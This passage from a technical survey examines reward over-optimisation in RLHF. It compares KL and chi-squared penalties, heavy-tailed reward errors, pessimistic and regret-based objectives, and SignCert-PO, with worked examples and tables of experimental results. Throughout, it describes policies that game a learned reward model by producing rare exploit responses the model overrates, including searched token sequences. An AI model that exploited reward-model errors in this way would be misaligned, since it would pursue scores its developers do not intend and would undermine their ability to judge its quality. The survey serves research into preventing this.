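With q at one in a thousand and a lead of one point, this gives:

| β | Probability of the exploit | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 6.9 |

The exploit becomes the more likely response once β falls below Δ / log[(1 − q)/q], which is 0.145 here. Making the exploit ten times rarer would lower this threshold only to 0.109. A two-point lead would double either threshold, so the right β depends on the size of errors that the developer has not yet seen. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty gave no better gold score at a given divergence than stopping early.

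### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a very small KL divergence from the starting policy can be unsafe if the reward model makes huge errors often enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

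To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t. Those responses contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward, whatever the threshold. As t increases they make up a smaller share of the output, and the divergence shrinks. For illustration, let the probability that a score exceeds t be 1/t³, and let c be 10:

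| Threshold | Share of responses above it | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 |

If scores were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0024 nats would allow a gain of at most 0.07 standard deviations. True quality hardly changes if its own distribution is light-tailed, because the policy still behaves almost exactly as it did at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

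Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result: if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. This can fail without independence, even when the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. In one of their counterexamples, quality is normally distributed, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality and are zero for the rest. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. The paper says true quality approaches the average in this case. It actually approaches one standard deviation above average, but either way further selection stops helping.

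To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

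Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. This is weak evidence of safety, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

If real reward models are light-tailed, something other than heavy tails must explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so optimising for high error also favours features that people dislike. They acknowledge other possibilities, including heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models.

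Their theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. They consider the danger greater when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then gain reward by making rare exploits more extreme. Capping the reward removes the problem but can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

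### Chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = ½ × the average, over responses y drawn from π₀, of [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1]²

The reason for this choice is a bound on the reward model's error. Suppose its root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses is ε. Its average error under a new policy equals the average, under the starting policy, of the error multiplied by the probability ratio π/π₀. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

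ε √(1 + 2χ²).

A small KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.0024 has a chi-squared divergence of about five million.

In the two-response example, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty writes the exploit with probability q + q(1 − q)Δ/β, capped at 1. This probability grows linearly with 1/β, whereas under the KL penalty it can grow exponentially. A fair comparison should also consider useful improvement, so the next table adds a second prompt, on which the starting policy gives a better answer 30% of the time and the reward model correctly scores that answer one point higher.

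| Penalty | Rare exploit, initially 0.1% | Common better answer, initially 30% |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| KL, β = 0.42 | 1.1% | 82% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 1.1% | 100% |

Both the stronger KL penalty and the chi-squared penalty limit the exploit to 1.1%, but the chi-squared penalty keeps all of the common improvement. Its drawback is that it limits rare responses that really are excellent as much as it limits exploits.

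Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method called χPO, which changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀, χPO uses

π/π₀ + log(π/π₀).

The logarithm adds a KL penalty. Without it, the chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, which would invalidate the algebra behind DPO.

With n preference pairs, χPO provably falls short of any comparison policy π* by an amount that scales at most as √(C/n). The coverage C is the average of π*/π₀ over the responses that π* generates. It is about 4.3 if π* is best-of-8 sampling and about 500 for best-of-1,000. DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent, even when π* is well covered.

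The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the network can represent the best penalised policy. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. With a range of 5, that factor is about 22,000, so the theorem describes how the need for data grows, but developers cannot use it to calculate how much to collect. Choosing the best β would require knowing C. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can offer this kind of guarantee for every pattern of preferences, including cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

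They tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the win rate against a baseline at the end of training, averaged over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
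| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings (top row), the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that poor settings do much less damage. Some of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, because the χPO policies stayed closer to the starting policy at the same β. χPO still lost 8 points between the second and fourth passes at the higher β, so it reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it.

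### A bound based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at a chi-squared penalty by another route. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ above zero under the starting policy's behaviour. Measure each reward in standard deviations under that policy. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a part that is uncorrelated with it. No policy can raise the uncorrelated part by more than √χ², where χ² omits the factor of ½ that Huang and colleagues use. It follows that

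true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a more accurate proxy needs a weaker penalty.

The bound is demanding for best-of-n sampling. If proxy scores are normally distributed, it guarantees an improvement when ρ exceeds 0.42 for n = 4, 0.76 for n = 16, and 0.99 for n = 1,000. Selection often helps at much lower correlations, but the bound must hold for the worst pattern of errors consistent with ρ.

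The divergence in this theorem covers both the situations a policy encounters over time and the actions it takes in them. For a chatbot that writes one response to each prompt, this is equivalent to measuring divergence between actions alone, because there are no later situations. The two measures differ for an agent that acts repeatedly. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the starting policy's actions but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. With the best penalty strength, penalising the KL divergence between actions gave a true reward of −73,400, no better than the starting policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on the whole course of treatment gave −47,600.

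The two penalties gave much closer results with language models. A larger reward model served as the true reward, and the starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty (0.27), though the chi-squared results varied less.

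### The worst plausible reward model

Both divergences restrict the policy without asking which reward models the data could support. Pessimistic methods do ask. They consider a set of plausible reward models and maximise

the lowest average reward that any model in the set gives the policy.

Suppose the set contains every reward model whose final-layer weights lie within a distance ε of the fitted ones. The lowest average reward is then the fitted average minus ε times the length of the policy's average feature vector. This penalty is larger if the policy's responses have large features in a consistent direction. AdvPO takes a similar approach, using the reward model's training data to determine which weight changes are plausible. The variance-penalised ensembles in the previous section apply the same idea with a handful of models.

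Searching for the worst reward model at every step sounds expensive, but in 2024 Zhihan Liu and colleagues proved that an ordinary supervised-learning term can do the same job. An adversary chooses a reward model r to minimise

(average r under π) − (average r on baseline responses) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1/η) × (loss of r on the comparisons),

while the policy π maximises the same quantity. The last term makes reward models that contradict the comparisons expensive for the adversary, and η sets how far it can depart from them. Subtracting the reward on baseline responses removes the arbitrary zero point.

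If one can solve for the policy before the reward model, the adversary disappears. DPO's formula for the reward in terms of the policy can then replace r, and the problem becomes to minimise

(1/η) × (DPO loss) − β × (average log-probability of the baseline responses).

The second part is the standard supervised learning loss. It discourages the policy from replacing responses that resemble the data with ones about which the comparisons contain no information. Yan and colleagues added a likelihood term of the same form to minimum risk training, and this stopped their translation system from producing hotel reviews.

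Huang and colleagues dispute how much this proof covers. Changing the order of the two steps requires a convexity condition, which roughly means that the network must be able to represent any blend of two policies it can represent. Language models don't satisfy this condition. In their counterexample, two rare responses never appear in the comparisons, so the fitted reward model may prefer the wrong one, and adding the supervised term does not prevent over-optimisation. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but the term may still help in practice.

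### Reward limits and unfamiliar text

When a reward has several components, each may stop being informative at a different point. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constrained RLHF in 2023 to deal with this. If θᵢ is the level beyond which component i no longer tracks quality, a simple version maximises

the sum of the average rewards rᵢ − β KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to (average rᵢ) ≤ θᵢ for every i.

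Training gives each component a weight of 1 − μᵢ. The multiplier μᵢ rises while the component is above its limit, which reduces the component's weight and can make it negative. Training could therefore stop rewarding a summariser for extra coverage once it had covered enough, while still rewarding it for better fluency. The method assumes that each component's turning point is at a single level. Moskovitz and colleagues found that these levels depend on how the components are correlated, so testing each component separately may give the wrong limits. Finding the right limits also requires some measurements of true quality.

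Dai and colleagues (2025) instead discourage responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), lowers the estimated value of only those continuations that the data does not support. The policy can therefore move far from its starting point as long as its responses resemble the training data. The method assumes that the reward model is reliable wherever it has training data, so it would not remove a preference for length learned from ordinary comparisons. BSPO has had mixed results in other researchers' comparisons, including the next two experiments.

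### Regret instead of reward

Pessimism can make a policy too cautious to improve. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose minimising worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the policy that would be best under the true reward.

For one prompt, let πᵢ be the probability of response i and r̂ᵢ its proxy reward. An adversary may change the rewards by a total of δ. Maximising the worst-case reward then means maximising

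the sum of πᵢ r̂ᵢ − δ × (the largest πᵢ),

whereas minimising the worst-case regret means maximising

the sum of πᵢ r̂ᵢ − (the largest value of r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ).

The penalty in the upper formula is the same whichever response has the most probability. The lower formula penalises a policy for giving too little probability to a response with a high score. With rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for three responses, the best policies are:

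| Total change allowed (δ) | Best policy for worst-case reward | Best policy for worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 10 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 47%, 37%, 17% |

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, the regret method achieves at least as much true quality as the method it is meant to improve on. But in over-optimisation, the proxy often ranks responses incorrectly. If the response with a score of 3 is an exploit, the regret method produces it 75% of the time in the top row, compared with 50% for the original method.

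A language model has too many possible responses for an exact solution, so the practical version adds a bonus to the reward of each sampled response during GRPO. It uses no explicit KL penalty. The allowance δ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable there.

The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy and used a separate, larger reward model as the judge. They ran each method five times and recorded its highest average gain over the starting policy:

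| Method | Highest gold gain | KL divergence at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 0.94 | 33 |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 1.00 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 42 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |

Optimising for the worst-case reward lost a third of PPO's gain. The regret method did best, but only when it used both the growing allowance and a bonus spread smoothly over the samples. A version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled response reached 1.17. The proxy and the judge both came from the DeBERTa family, so they may share errors that this comparison cannot detect.

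### Updates whose direction could flip

GRPO makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily a small change to the reward model would reverse the direction of this update.

The advantage A of a response is its reward minus the group average. If the reward model has a linear final layer with weights w, then A = w · (h − h̄), where h is the response's feature vector and h̄ is the group's average. Changing the weights by a distance ε can change A by at most ε times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change that could reverse the sign is therefore

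Δ = |A| / (length of h − h̄).

The SignCert-PO method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.6, but one is 2 units from the group's average features and the other is 6 units away. Their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.1. With ε at 0.15, the advantages become 0.3 and −0.3. Training still reinforces the typical response, but now makes the unusual one less likely. The method therefore reverses fragile updates, those with Δ below ε, rather than just dropping them. It chooses ε for each batch so that a set fraction of responses has Δ below ε.

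The researchers tested the method with the gold-model design. The table gives the percentage of responses that the judge preferred to a human-written response. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the 1-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for larger policies. "Plain" is GRPO with a KL penalty, and the ensemble is variance-penalised.

| Task and policy | Plain | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
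|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO performed best in five of the six settings and took almost no extra time. Its lead was largest where plain training had done very badly, and nearly zero for the strongest summarisation policy. It also helped most when the reward model had learned from relatively few comparisons. BSPO beat plain training in four settings but scored 27 percentage points below it with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen summariser, although that result comes from a single run. The ensembles did poorly on summaries, whereas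 Coste and colleagues had reported gains from ensembles. Ono and colleagues built each ensemble from three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, but using larger models did not improve the result for the Pythia 1B summariser.

SignCert-PO considers changes only to the final layer, but its measure also predicted which advantage signs would stay the same under changes to the whole reward model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. A more basic limitation is that a sign can be both robust and wrong. If a reward model confidently overrates lists, a small change to its weights will not reverse the advantage of a response with a list, and SignCert-PO will reinforce that response.

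### Whether conservatism is only early stopping

Conservative objectives can change the result of training as well as its speed. In the two-prompt example, the chi-squared penalty allows more useful improvement than the KL penalty at the same risk from the rare exploit. This is a counterexample to a general objection that Gao and colleagues' result for the KL penalty suggests, which is that conservative objectives may only slow training down, so that it ends before the damage becomes obvious.

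To test the objection, one should compare a conservative method with the best point that ordinary training reaches, because beating a run that has already collapsed proves little. The studies come close to this comparison to different degrees:

| Study | Judge | How far training went | Ordinary method | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to four passes through the data | 55.8% (best final result, DPO) | 56.5% (χPO) |
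| Laidlaw and colleagues | Larger reward model | Far enough for unpenalised training to fall below the starting policy | Gain of 0.44 (best KL penalty) | Gain of 0.57 (chi-squared) |
| Wang and colleagues | Larger reward model | Past the peak | Gain of 1.27 (GRPO's peak) | Gain of 1.43 (regret) |
| Ono and colleagues | Larger reward model | Past the ordinary method's peak near 100 nats | Peak gold score | Higher final gold score |

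The last row, from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia summariser, answers the objection most directly. Plain training stopped at its best point would still have had a lower gold score than SignCert-PO had at the end of training. Wang and colleagues' comparison of peak scores supports the same conclusion. The best conservative methods therefore seem to do somewhat more than stop early, but their advantage over well-timed stopping is much smaller than their advantage over a collapsed policy. No human raters judged any of these results.

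SignCert-PO does not make the KL penalty unnecessary either. When the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. When β was 0.005 or 0.01, adding SignCert-PO worked better than using the penalty alone.

Conservative methods may be easier to use than early stopping if they work over a wide range of settings, as χPO did. But most of these experiments used the judge to choose the settings. Ono and colleagues tuned every method by its gold win rate, Laidlaw and colleagues reported the penalty strength with the best true reward, and Wang and colleagues used the stronger reward model to set the initial allowance and tune the rest. A developer with those measurements could also use them to decide when to stop.
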